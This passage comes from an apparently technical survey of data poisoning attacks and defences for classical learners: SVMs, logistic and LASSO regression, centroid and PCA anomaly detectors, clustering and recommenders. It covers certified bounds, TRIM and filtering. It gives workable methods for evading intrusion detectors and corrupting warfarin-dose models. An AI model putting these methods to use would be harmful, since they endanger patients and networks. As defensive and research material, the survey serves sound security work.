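| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.0% | 20.0 | 248% | 6.1 | 12.1 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 23.8 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 18.3 | 5.5 |
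| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.7% | 24.8 | 108% | 13.2 | 20.2 | 4.4 |

With the amount of poison at the threshold τ, the drops came within about two percentage points of those at the target. But 3% of poison, which is far below the threshold and so too little to reach the target, still did a large part of the damage in most cases.

The values of τ in the table are also not proven limits. Lu and colleagues calculated them with the formula for two classes because it predicted the results better. The limit they prove for many classes is about a quarter of the table's value for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about an eleventh for TinyImageNet. For neural networks, that limit is only a necessary condition.

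The large drops depend partly on pixel values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to that range, the drop on MNIST at the 3% budget fell to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the three-layer network and 5.9 for the convolutional one. The clipped attack is still clearly better than TGDA, but a system that accepts only valid images would be much safer than it appears from the table. They also retrained from the same random seed for every attack, so the results do not show how much the damage varies with the starting point.

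### How to pick a target

Fixing the target model first makes the poison easier to find, but the attacker still has to find a good target. Koh and colleagues collect test examples on which the clean model has a high loss, flip their labels, and train on several copies of them along with the clean data. The resulting model makes more errors on the test set but should still fit the clean data fairly well, because the flipped labels mostly agree with what the clean model predicted. They tried 48 such targets for Enron and kept the one that did the most damage. Suya and colleagues borrowed this method. The method is a heuristic, so a better target may exist.

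An overly ambitious target can waste poisoning points. When Suya and colleagues aimed for 15% error on the digits 1 and 7, the support vector machine still had 97.3% accuracy after about 3,700 poisoning points, and accuracy fell sharply only with the last 2,500. When they aimed for 10% error, about 3,300 points lowered accuracy to 90.9%. But Koh and colleagues found that missing an ambitious target sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a modest one. The attacker therefore has to try several targets, retrain with the poisoning points for each and measure the error.

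If training ends exactly at the target model, the trained model makes the same predictions as the target, so the attacker knows its errors on any examples available beforehand. The attacker is less certain of its error on new data, particularly after tuning the target to a small test set.

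## How much damage is possible, and what defences change

The error rates given so far come from known attacks, so the worst case may be higher. Ruling out a more damaging attack requires a *ceiling*, a proven limit on the damage any choice of poisoning points can do. The true maximum lies between the damage from the best known attack and the lowest known ceiling, and the two can be far apart.

### A ceiling that covers every attack

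Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, compute a ceiling for a defender who removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds εn points to n clean ones. Let F be the set of all points that the filter accepts, and L_clean(w) the average loss of a model w on the clean data. The loss on a poisoning point is never negative, so

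L_clean(w) ≤ L_clean(w) + (1/n) Σ_poison ℓ(w; x, y).

The learner minimises the right-hand side. The trained model therefore scores no worse on it than any other model v that the learner could have chosen, and no poisoning point can cost v more than the worst point in F. Whatever the attacker adds, the clean loss of the trained model is at most

U(v) = L_clean(v) + ε max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(v; x, y).

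The formula no longer depends on the attack, so anyone who has the clean data can compute a valid ceiling by picking a model v and finding the accepted point that v fits worst. The v with the smallest U(v) gives the lowest ceiling. With the hinge loss, a ceiling on the loss is also a ceiling on the error, because every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1.

To turn this into a statement about test error, Steinhardt and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the clean training loss is close to the test loss, which holds for a large enough dataset if the weights are bounded. The second is that the model would hardly change if the filter kept the clean outliers. This second assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the thresholds in their illustrations are set at the 70th percentile of the clean data and so remove a good part of it. The argument also requires training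 to find the true minimum, so it does not apply to neural networks.

A small example shows how loose such a ceiling can be. Half of the clean examples lie at x = 1 with the label + and half at x = −1 with the label −. The learner minimises the hinge loss without a regularisation penalty, and the system accepts inputs between −u and u. The model f(x) = x has zero loss on the clean data. Its worst accepted point is x = u with the label −, where the loss is 1 + u, so the ceiling is ε(1 + u).

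Here we can also work out the true maximum. If ε(1 + u) is below 1, training always saves more by fitting the clean examples than it loses on the poison, and no attack does any harm. Above 1, poison at u with the label − makes the machine classify every input as negative. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, this gives:

| Largest accepted input, u | Ceiling on the error | Largest error an attack can cause |
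|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 0% |
| 30 | 93% | 0% |
| 40 | none below 100% | at least 50% |

The ceiling is valid in every row, but it is not much use at u = 10, because all the loss it counts comes from the poison, which the trained machine fails to fit. A ceiling of this kind is tight only when the trained machine fits the poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues search for a good v with an early version of the min-max attack described in the previous section, and record U in every round. After εn rounds, the lowest U is the ceiling, and the points found in those rounds form an attack. If the loss is convex and the poison cannot influence the filter, the gap between the ceiling and the training loss that this attack causes shrinks to zero as the number of points grows. This guarantee covers the training loss on clean and poisoned data together, but not the test error.

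*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* first tests its method on support vector machines behind an idealised filter, which combines the L2 and slab filters and knows the true average of each class. For the digits 1 and 7, and for the Dogfish photographs, the upper bound on the loss stayed below 0.1 even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The certified upper bounds on the error were 7% and 10%, and no attack tried in the paper pushed the error above 4%. Gradient ascent did clearly less damage than the min-max attack, apparently because it got stuck in local optima.

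Text was much easier to attack. On the IMDB film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the idealised filter. The ceilings for IMDB and the Enron emails were well above what the attacks achieved, partly because the ceiling allows fractional word counts, which are impossible in real documents. For IMDB, the researchers had to round the attack's fractional counts to whole numbers because the exact problem was too large for their solver.

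### Why some datasets are hard to poison

The difference between digits and text could mean that digits are safe, or only that nobody has found the right attack on them. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four attacks on linear support vector machines with no filter: the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, and one that adds points one at a time until the model reaches a target. Each attack could add poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data. The four attacks mostly did about equally well on the same dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets.

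Suya and colleagues explain the variation with two ratios. They project the data onto the weights of the clean classifier and measure the distance between the two class averages, which they call the *separability*. The first ratio is the separability divided by the spread within the classes, and the second is the separability divided by the width of the region where the attacker may place points.

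| Dataset | Error before | Increase, in points | Separability / spread | Separability / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult, census records | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

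Low error before an attack does not show that a dataset is robust to poisoning. To make the filtered version of Enron, the researchers removed the 3% of emails closest to the clean boundary. This nearly eliminated the errors made without poisoning but did not improve robustness. Adult had many such errors, yet poisoning did little additional damage.

Seven datasets, two of them nearly identical, are weak evidence for a general rule. The spread ratio alone would rank Dogfish as safer than the digits 4 and 9, although poisoning did more damage to it. Only the width ratio puts the two in the right order. The values for Adult depend on excluding test examples that the clean model already misclassifies. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation, but they also varied one factor at a time on the digits 1 and 7 and saw vulnerability change gradually with it, which is better evidence of a cause.

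With the full training set, the increase for the digits 1 and 7 was small, which suggests that a shortage of clean examples caused much of the damage in the 2012 experiments on that pair.

For one simple case, they derive the best possible attack exactly. The data have one feature, the two classes are equally common, and each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, with a distance d between the averages. The machine can choose its offset freely, but its slope must be 1 or −1. The best attack then places all its poison at the two ends of the accepted range, u and −u, with the labels that contradict the clean data. It has one of two effects. If the budget and u are large enough, the slope flips and the error becomes Φ(d/2σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. Otherwise the boundary moves by some distance s and the error is

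½Φ((2s − d)/2σ) + ½Φ((−2s − d)/2σ).

Suppose the averages are at −2 and 2, σ is 1 and the budget is 3%. The clean error is 2.28%. If u is below about 96, the best attack moves the boundary by 0.12 and raises the error to 2.36%, a change too small to notice. Above that value, the slope flips and the error jumps to 97.7%. Hardly any clean example lies further than 6 from zero, so a crude limit on inputs would make this task almost immune.

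Restricting the slope makes the machine seem more robust than it is. In the earlier example with clean points at 1 and −1, restricting the slope to 1 or −1 would double the amount of poison needed, because a machine with a free slope fails when its slope shrinks to zero, long before the slope would reverse.

For other distributions, Suya and colleagues give only an upper bound, which is U(v) evaluated at the clean model. For the hinge loss, this equals the clean loss plus ε(1 + width), where width is the width of the accepted region in the direction of the clean model's weights. The first term is small when the classes are compact and well separated, and the second is small when the region is narrow. The bound supports the choice of the two ratios but, as they acknowledge, does not predict the damage.

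They also prove that, if the attacker may use any point that could occur in the clean data, a larger budget never makes the best attack weaker, because the attacker can always use the extra budget on points that leave the model unchanged. If the model's error falls as the budget grows, that is therefore a sign that the attack is not optimal.

### Logistic regression: an exact reformulation

Costa and colleagues addressed the remaining gap directly for logistic regression with a ridge penalty and no filter. Their attacker chooses the features of the poisoning points, whose labels alternate between the classes, to maximise the loss on the clean training data. Because the training problem has exactly one solution, they can replace it with its stationarity condition without changing which attacks are possible.

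The result is a single optimisation problem, but a hard one. The stationarity condition contains the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the curve that turns a score θ into a probability, multiplied by the unknown features of the poison. Costa and colleagues remove most of this difficulty with two new variables. The first, α, stands for the value of the sigmoid. The loss on one example is φ(θ) = log(1 + eᶿ), where θ is positive if the model gets the example wrong, and by a standard inequality from convex analysis

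φ(θ) + α log α + (1 − α) log(1 − α) − αθ ≥ 0,

with equality only when α is exactly the sigmoid of θ. If the sum of these expressions over all examples must not exceed zero, each of them has to be zero, so a single constraint forces every α to its correct value. With the help of the stationarity condition, they can write that constraint in convex form.

Substituting the second variable, h, for the product of α and the poison's features x makes the stationarity condition linear. The only non-convex part left is the equation h = αx for each poisoning point, which contains products of two unknowns with known ranges. A global solver can split those ranges into ever smaller pieces and bound the products on each piece.

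Training used 30% of each of eight datasets. The accuracy drops below come from the local solver, averaged over five random splits. The last two columns show how far the lowest upper bound from an hour-long global run exceeds the best attack found, measured in clean training loss on one split. The percentages at the top give the amount of poison as a share of the clean training set.

| Dataset | Accuracy drop, 5% | Accuracy drop, 20% | Gap, 5% | Gap, 20% |
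|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy, breast cancer | 1.4 points | 9.9 | 62% | 70% |
| Smarket, stock index direction | 1.2 | 0.3 | 4% | 16% |
| fgl, glass fragments | 1.5 | 17.1 | 9% | 28% |
| College, type of university | 14.4 | 18.5 | 23% | 27% |
| OJ, juice brand | 3.5 | 9.3 | 20% | 32% |
| Banknote, counterfeits | 13.2 | 28.7 | 18% | 26% |
| Ionosphere, radar | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18% | 24% |
| Spambase, spam | 26.0 | 26.7 | 6% | 12% |

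None of the gaps closed, but the reformulation still made a large difference. On the original version of the problem, the solver never improved on an upper bound that requires no search. The trained model can't have a higher training loss than a model whose coefficients are all zero, which gives every example a probability of one half and has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per example. On Biopsy at the 5% budget, this bound is 227% above the best attack, while the bound from the reformulation is 62% above it.

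The two smallest gaps are on Spambase and Smarket, where the attacks had little room to do more damage. On Spambase, the best attack at the 5% budget reached a loss of about 0.66 per clean example, close to the 0.69 of a model that only guesses. On Smarket, the clean model was right only 51.2% of the time, so the small drop in accuracy after poisoning is not evidence of robustness. That drop also shrinks as the budget grows. This is consistent with the theorem about larger budgets, because the attack maximises the loss, which did rise.

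On Biopsy, by contrast, the best attack at the 5% budget reached a loss of only about 0.22 per example, so the 1.4-point drop in accuracy may understate the danger.

Banknote lost more accuracy at the 20% budget than any other dataset, even though it has only four features besides the constant. An attacker therefore doesn't need a large number of features to do damage, although the text datasets suggest that it may help. Costa and colleagues suspect that the damage depends on how far the clean examples lie from the boundary and how strongly the allowed points can influence the coefficients, but they tested neither. They also added the same penalty to the sum of the losses for every dataset, which distorts the comparison because the penalty carries more weight in a small dataset than in a large one.

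### A shortcut without the bilevel problem

The methods above try to find or bound the best attack, but an attacker may be content with a good one. BetaPoisoning, a simpler method from *The Hammer and the Nut*, does not use the learner at all. The attacker picks a class to damage, looks for a point where examples of that class are most densely packed, and adds that point with the wrong label. The density estimate is a sum of bell curves centred on examples from a separate dataset, so the attacker needs neither the training data nor the model's parameters.

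To save time, the method builds each poisoning point as a weighted mixture of a few randomly chosen examples and adjusts only the weights. For digits, 15 examples were enough, so the method adjusts 15 weights instead of 784 pixel values. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values per image, 30 examples worked best.

BetaPoisoning also matched the gradient attack on CIFAR-10 and against logistic regression, with training sets of 300 or 400 images. It sometimes did more damage than the gradient attack when the penalty on the weights was weak (C = 100). BetaPoisoning took about 7 to 11 seconds to produce a full set of poison, while the gradient attack took 6 to 17 times as long against support vector machines. The difference was greatest for logistic regression on CIFAR-10, where the gradient attack took 1.8 to 4.9 hours.

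The position that BetaPoisoning chooses can be far from the best one, as the paper's two-dimensional example shows. In the example with clean points at 1 and −1, it would place its poison on top of the clean examples, where the poison has no effect until it amounts to half of the clean data. Small training sets and large budgets probably contributed to the good results on images. Those results also show how weak the gradient attack can be, but they don't establish how much damage is possible. The comparison leaves out the KKT and min-max attacks, which are also fast and don't depend on step-by-step ascent.

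### Filters that the poison can move

A real filter has to estimate the class averages from data that include the poison. In a second experiment, Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker exploit this. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the error on the digits 1 and 7 rose from 1% to 40%, compared with a ceiling of 7% for the idealised filter. On Dogfish, the error rose from 1% to 22%.

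The attack puts nearly all its poisoned points in one place. This cluster pulls the average of its class towards itself, which changes the direction of the line between the two class averages. The filter measures distances along that line, so it accepts points it would otherwise have rejected, including the cluster itself.

At budgets of 5% or less, poisoning could do little damage on the digits, where the worst training loss was 0.12. This agrees with the small effect that Koh and colleagues found at a 3% budget. The ceilings for movable filters are less rigorous than the others because Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the worst mixture of poison locations partly by random sampling.

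Even a filter that works as intended may not help enough. Suya and colleagues applied the same pair of distance filters to Enron. The best attack raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters and from 3.2% to 28.8% with them. The filters narrowed the accepted region, raising the ratio of separability to width from 0.01 to 0.11, about twice the value for Dogfish. But filtering out the attacker's most extreme points doesn't move the classes apart. The ratio of separability to spread stayed at 1.18, so the classes overlapped as much as before.

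Better features can reduce the damage. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from neural networks of increasing quality, and rejected any input outside the range of the clean features. Both ratios rose as the networks improved, and the damage fell as they rose, with a correlation of −0.98. The networks' own training data included trucks and ships, but the researchers report similar conclusions when they left those classes out. The defence relies on the network itself not being poisoned.

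### Retuning the penalty

A stronger penalty keeps the weights small, which limits how far the poison can shift the model but worsens the fit to clean data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, tested the defender described earlier, who retunes the penalty on a small trusted dataset. The attacker maximises the loss on that dataset, while the defender chooses the penalty strength λ to minimise it. The researchers alternate gradient ascent on the poison with gradient descent on λ.

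The attacks targeted logistic regression on three pairs of image classes: the digits 0 and 8, T-shirts and pullovers, and dogs and fish. The attacker knew the data, the model and the strength of the regularization penalty, λ. With a very weak penalty, or one tuned on clean data and kept fixed, test error rose steeply as the poison increased. With a very strong penalty, test error hardly rose, but it was noticeably higher without poison. The retuned penalty did as well as the clean-tuned one without poison, and its test error stayed close to that of the very strong one under attack.

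In the ridge example with one weight and penalty ½λw², the most harmful poisoning point, at x = 6, gives w = −7/(41 + λ). With λ = 1, the validation loss is 0.681. A defender who retunes λ would keep raising it, which limits the damage by shrinking w towards zero and the loss towards 0.5. If the poison is at x = 1 instead, the defender does best with no penalty.

Retuning therefore lowers the worst-case loss in this example from 0.681 to 0.5. But the attacker can now cause a loss of 0.5 from any position at or beyond 2.5, and the defender limits the loss to 0.5 only by ignoring the feature. On clean data, such a large penalty would raise the loss from 0.014 to almost 0.5, so it makes sense only during the attack.

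Some of the improvement on images may come from a weaker attack. Against a fixed λ, the attacker optimises a fixed objective, but when λ changes, the alternating steps can at best settle at a point where neither side gains from a small move. Nobody has computed an upper bound on the damage an attacker could do against this defender. The method also needs the trusted examples. Without them, the defender would have to tune λ on held-out data from the same poisoned source, and might well choose the penalty that helps the attack.

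## Attacks built for other classical learners

Support vector machines and logistic regression learn a boundary between classes. Other common methods average their training data, select features, predict numbers or group similar examples. Each method computes its result differently, so an attacker has to work out for each one how a poisoning point changes the result.

### Dragging an average

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever looks different. The *centroid* detector computes the average of n normal examples and flags a new example if it is farther than r from that average. Because normal traffic changes over time, the detector keeps learning from the examples it accepts. An attacker whose exploit lies just outside the accepted region wants to move the region until it covers the exploit.

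If 100 training points have an average of 0 and r is 1, a poisoning point at 1 moves the average to 0.0099. The attacker can then place the next point at 1.0099, which moves the average to 0.0197. An attacker who places each new point at the new edge can move the average any distance, whereas repeating the point at 1 could never move it past 1.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove that this is the best strategy if the attacker always aims in the direction of the exploit. With the shift D measured in radii, i poisoning points achieve at most D = ln(1 + i/n) if the detector remembers every example, because each new point counts for less. If the average always stands for a fixed number n of examples, the shift is i/n. For n = 100:

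| Shift of the average, in radii | Points needed, everything remembered | Points needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 173 | 100 |
| 3 | about 1,900 | 300 |

A long memory therefore defends well against large shifts, but it also stops the detector from following real changes in traffic. Kloft and Laskov also tested a detector that discards the stored example closest to each new one, which preserves variety. In simulations, attacks still moved the average at a steady rate, and faster when the data had more dimensions.

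These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, clean traffic keeps pulling the average back. At each step the poison pushes with strength ν and the clean data pull with strength (1 − ν)D, so the expected shift never exceeds

D = ν/(1 − ν).

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can shift the region by at most 0.053 radii, however long the attack lasts. The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all clean traffic, but a shifted region may exclude some of it, which weakens the clean traffic's pull on the region. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard that returns the detector to a safe state and stops it from learning if the false alarm rate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5%, the limit for the same attacker is 0.058 radii.

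They tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and on exploits from 20 classes. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the accepted region, so by the formula an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. Proven limits rarely match experiments this closely. How well the limit protects a site depends on its traffic, since an attacker must send far more requests to reach 5% on a busy website than on a quiet one.

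The poison also has to be a valid web request. Kloft and Laskov put it in the body of a type of request that normally has no body, and a server should ignore that body. They built the content by joining pieces of real requests, and acknowledge that the resulting length could attract attention.

### Inflating a variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. A PCA-based detector treats variation along the top few directions as normal and flags an example if too much of it lies outside them. An attacker can hide a later flood of traffic by first poisoning the training data so that the flood's direction becomes one of the top few.

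Suppose the traffic has two features, with a variance of 4 along the first and 1 along the second, and the detector keeps one direction. The attacker adds points at a distance s from the clean average along the second feature, and they make up a share p of the whole training set. The second direction takes over when

p s² > 3.

With 5% poison, s must be about 7.7, and with 1% it must be about 17.3. After that, a flood along the second feature looks normal, while ordinary variation along the first may raise alarms. Because variance depends on squared distance, a few extreme points are more efficient than many moderate ones. A detector already running would flag such points, so the attacker may have to increase s gradually over several rounds of retraining.

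In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues injected traffic to mislead a PCA detector for denial-of-service floods. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues cite this attack in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018).

### Changing which features a model uses

LASSO is a form of linear regression with a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute weights. It selects features because this penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. The ridge penalty on squared weights only shrinks them, and the *elastic net* combines the two penalties.

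A linear model with one feature x, a label y and no offset shows why feature selection is fragile. If a is the average of xy over the training data and m is the average of x², then for positive a, LASSO gives the weight (a − λ)/m when a exceeds λ, and zero otherwise. Ridge regression gives a/(m + λ). With 100 clean examples, a = 0.12, m = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the weight is 0.04 under LASSO and 0.2 under ridge regression. If the attacker adds two points at x = 1 with the label −1, a falls to 0.098. This is below λ, so LASSO drops the feature, while the ridge weight falls by a fifth, to 0.16.

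Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, derived a poisoning gradient for all three methods. If the attacker moves feature k of the poisoning point x_c, and primes again mark rates of change, differentiating the optimality conditions gives

(A + λv) w′ + μ b′ = −(1/n) [x_c w_k + (f(x_c) − y_c) e_k],

μ·w′ + b′ = −w_k/n,

where A is the average of the products xᵢxᵢᵀ, μ is the average example, and e_k is a list of zeros with a 1 in position k. The number v is 1 for ridge regression, 0 for LASSO and in between for the elastic net.

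The absolute value in LASSO's penalty has a corner at zero, where many slopes are possible, and trying them all would be very slow. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by using the trained model's optimality condition to determine which slope applies. Their printed system of equations includes every feature, but an exact calculation should include only the selected ones, because a feature that LASSO has clearly discarded keeps its zero weight when the poisoning point moves slightly. The resulting gradient does not show when a feature is about to enter or leave the model, just as the gradient for a support vector machine does not show when a training point is about to change groups.

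The experiments used PDF files, some of them malware, with counts of 114 keywords as features. The researchers trained each model on 300 files and tested it on 5,000 others. Adding 75 poison files, 20% of the resulting training set, raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Adding copies of randomly chosen files with flipped labels did much less harm.

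Xiao and colleagues also compared the 30 and the 50 highest-weighted features before and after poisoning, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. For LASSO, the index fell almost to zero with less than 5% poison, or no more than 15 files. They conclude that an attacker can control feature selection almost arbitrarily, but the experiment shows only that an attacker can make the selection unlike the original one. They designed the attack to raise the loss, not to make the model choose particular features.

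Ridge regression's feature ranking changed least, probably because it spreads weight over more features. Xiao and colleagues point out that LASSO's reputation for robustness concerns random noise, whereas poisoning pushes consistently in one direction.

The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only 300 other files from the same source. This is consistent with the proof, mentioned earlier, that for LASSO an attacker who knows the actual training data can be strictly stronger, because the proof compares the best possible attacks and this experiment compares two runs of a local search.

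### Squared errors in regression

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a price or a dose, by minimising squared errors. A training point's pull on the fitted line is proportional to its distance from the line. The attacker can optimise the label too, which in regression is called the *response*.

Jagielski and colleagues work out the best direction for the response y_c when there is no penalty. Let f₀ be the model trained on clean data and f the poisoned one. The loss on the clean data then changes with y_c at the rate

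(2/n) [f(x_c) − f₀(x_c)].

If the poisoned line already passes above the clean one at x_c, raising y_c lifts the poisoned line further, so the attacker should set y_c to its maximum permitted value.

They attacked models of drug doses, loan interest rates and house prices, using 1,400 records for each task and a third of them for training. They scaled all values to lie between 0 and 1. As a baseline, they adapted the attack by Xiao and colleagues, copying random training points and replacing each response y with 1 − y. The following results are for LASSO on house prices, with poison making up 20% of the whole training set:

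| Starting response | What the attacker optimises | Data used to measure the loss | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | features | training | 0.054 |
| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | features | training | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | features and response | training | 0.052 |
| 1 − y, rounded to 0 or 1 | features and response | training | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | features and response | validation | 0.369 |

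Jagielski and colleagues recommend optimising the response, but in this case it made no difference as long as the attacker used the loss on the training data. The large gain came when the attacker also switched to a validation set. No attack in the table uses a validation set and changes only the features, so we can't tell from it how much each choice contributed. Choosing a better starting response tripled the error even without the other changes.

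The drug data concern warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies from patient to patient. At the same 20% budget, poisoning changed the LASSO model's recommended dose by at least 139% for half of the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth. At 8%, it still changed the dose by at least 75% for half of the patients. Errors this large would be dangerous, although a doctor would probably notice many of them. The experiment used a research dataset rather than a working medical system.

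A much simpler attack did nearly as much damage as the gradient attack. It draws random points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, and rounds each feature to 0 or 1. It then gets the model's prediction for each point and sets the response to whichever end of the range is further from that prediction. The attack took about a tenth of a second on the house data, compared with more than five minutes for the gradient attack. For LASSO on the loan data, it did 11% more damage than the best gradient attack, so the gradient attack had not found the optimum there.

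When Jagielski and colleagues built their gradient attack on a substitute dataset, the resulting error was between 0.48 and 1.78 times the error from the attack built on the real data. Ratios above 1 suggest that the attack on the real data did not always find the best poison, although chance differences in the test data could also push a ratio above 1.

### TRIM and its guarantee

Jagielski and colleagues also propose a defence called TRIM, for a defender who knows that the training set contains n clean points and p poisoned ones but not which points are poisoned.

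1. Fit the model to n points chosen at random.
2. Find the n points that this model fits best.
3. Fit the model to those points, and repeat step 2 until the loss stops falling.

Against the gradient attack, TRIM kept the error of ridge regression and LASSO at most 1% above the error without poison on all three tasks. Older methods often failed. When ridge regression was used to predict house prices, the attack multiplied its error by 60. RANSAC, which repeatedly fits random subsets of the data to find outliers, reduced this to 4.7 times the error without poison. Huber regression, which penalises large errors less heavily, increased the error further.

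TRIM also has a theoretical guarantee. Let α = p/n be the budget as a share of the clean data, and suppose TRIM finds the best possible choice of n points. Then the resulting model has a mean squared error of at most

L/(1 − α)

on some (1 − α)n of the clean points, where L is the training loss of the model fitted to clean data only. For α = 20%, this is 1.25 times L. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on all the clean data will be similar, because a large subset should resemble the whole.

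That step fails against a careful attacker. Suppose 90 patients lack a genetic marker and need a dose of 0, while 10 patients have the marker and need doses close to 1 that vary slightly. The attacker adds 10 identical points with the marker and a dose of 0. The 100 points that fit best are now the 90 patients without the marker and the 10 poisoned points, because the poisoned points fit perfectly and the real patients with the marker do not. TRIM's ideal solution discards those patients and assigns a dose of 0 to everyone with the marker. The guarantee still holds for the other 90, but the error on the whole clean set rises from nearly zero to about 0.1.

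The practical algorithm may also stop at a local optimum, to which the guarantee does not apply. The experiments used poison designed against undefended regression, so they do not show how well TRIM works against an attacker who plans for it. TRIM also needs an estimate of the amount of poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tried estimates between 0 and 10% and found that errors in either direction hurt, since a low estimate leaves poison in the data and a high one makes TRIM discard useful examples.

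### Categories and exact solutions

Many regression datasets contain categories, such as a house's neighbourhood. Software usually gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Earlier attacks treated these columns as ordinary numbers and rounded the result at the end.

Rounding a poisoning point to the nearest allowed value can make an attack much less effective. In the earlier ridge regression example with one weight, the most harmful position was x = 6, with a validation loss of 0.681. If the system accepted only x = 0 and x = 14, rounding would give x = 0 and a loss of 0.014, whereas x = 14 would give a loss of 0.620.

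*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) includes the categories in the optimisation problem itself. For each categorical feature, a poisoning point's column entries must be 0 or 1 and add up to 1. The stationarity condition replaces the training problem, as in the reformulation for logistic regression, and again multiplies unknown weights by unknown features, here sometimes twice.

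A solver needs bounds on every variable to handle such products, but the original problem doesn't bound the weights. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derive bounds from the fact that a fixed number of bounded poisoning points can move a ridge solution only a limited distance. Even so, Costa and colleagues report that only toy examples could be solved to global optimality. For larger problems, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use a heuristic, which produced a higher mean squared error than the previous best attack on both of their datasets.

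Suvak and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of reformulation to numerical features. Costa and colleagues report that the resulting attacks outperformed an earlier benchmark. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues describe the solutions as local optima, so a more harmful attack may exist. Exact mathematical formulations have produced stronger attacks on regression but have not yet established the worst case on datasets of realistic size.

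### Merging clusters

Clustering sorts unlabelled examples into groups, so an attacker can manipulate only features. One common method, single linkage, repeatedly joins the two groups whose nearest members are closest, and stops when every remaining gap exceeds a cut-off. If one group ends at 1, the next begins at 5 and the cut-off is 2.5, the method keeps them apart. A single poisoning point at 3 is 2 away from each group, so the method joins them. In general, bridging a gap g with a cut-off t takes about g/t points, whatever the size of the groups.

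*Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (Biggio, Pillai and colleagues, 2013) describes an attack that bridges gaps between clusters. According to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the attacker measures the distance between two clusters and places poisoned points between them until they almost merge. The attack needed few points on handwritten digits and malware samples, but the attacker had to know the data, the features and the clustering method.

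Against k-means, the attacker places the poison outside the data instead of between the groups. The k-means method divides the data into a fixed number of groups and minimises the squared distances to the group averages. Suppose it must form two groups from ten points at 0 and ten at 1. If the attacker adds one point beyond about 3.35, including it in either group would increase the squared distances so much that the best solution gives it a group of its own and merges the 20 real points.

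### Fake users in a recommender

Many recommenders use *matrix factorisation*. They describe every user by a short list of numbers u and every item by a list v, and predict a rating as u·v. Training fits both lists to the known ratings. If the users' lists are fixed, finding an item's list is an ordinary ridge regression:

v = (λI + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ rᵢuᵢ,

where rᵢ is the rating from user i. An attacker creates fake users and chooses their ratings.

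Suppose the model has one number per user and no penalty, and nine real users with u = 1 rate an item one point below average, so that v = −1. A fake user with u = 1 who rates the item two points above average raises v to −0.7. With u = 3, the same rating raises v to −0.17. A fake user's ratings of other items determine u, so an attacker can use those ratings to gain more influence over the target item.

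The gradient method needs modification for recommenders that represent each user and item as a list of numbers. When each list has two or more numbers, rotating all the lists together leaves every prediction unchanged, so training has infinitely many equally good solutions and the Hessian has no inverse. An attacker can still approximate the gradient by treating the users' lists as fixed while calculating how an item's list changes, and vice versa. Jagielski and colleagues cite *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) as extending the 2012 gradient attack to collaborative filtering, the task these recommenders perform.

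### Why trees give no gradient

A decision tree applies a series of tests to each input, such as whether x is greater than 4.5, and makes the same prediction for every input that follows the same path. Moving a training point slightly usually changes no predictions, but at certain positions it makes a different test the best one, and a whole branch may change.

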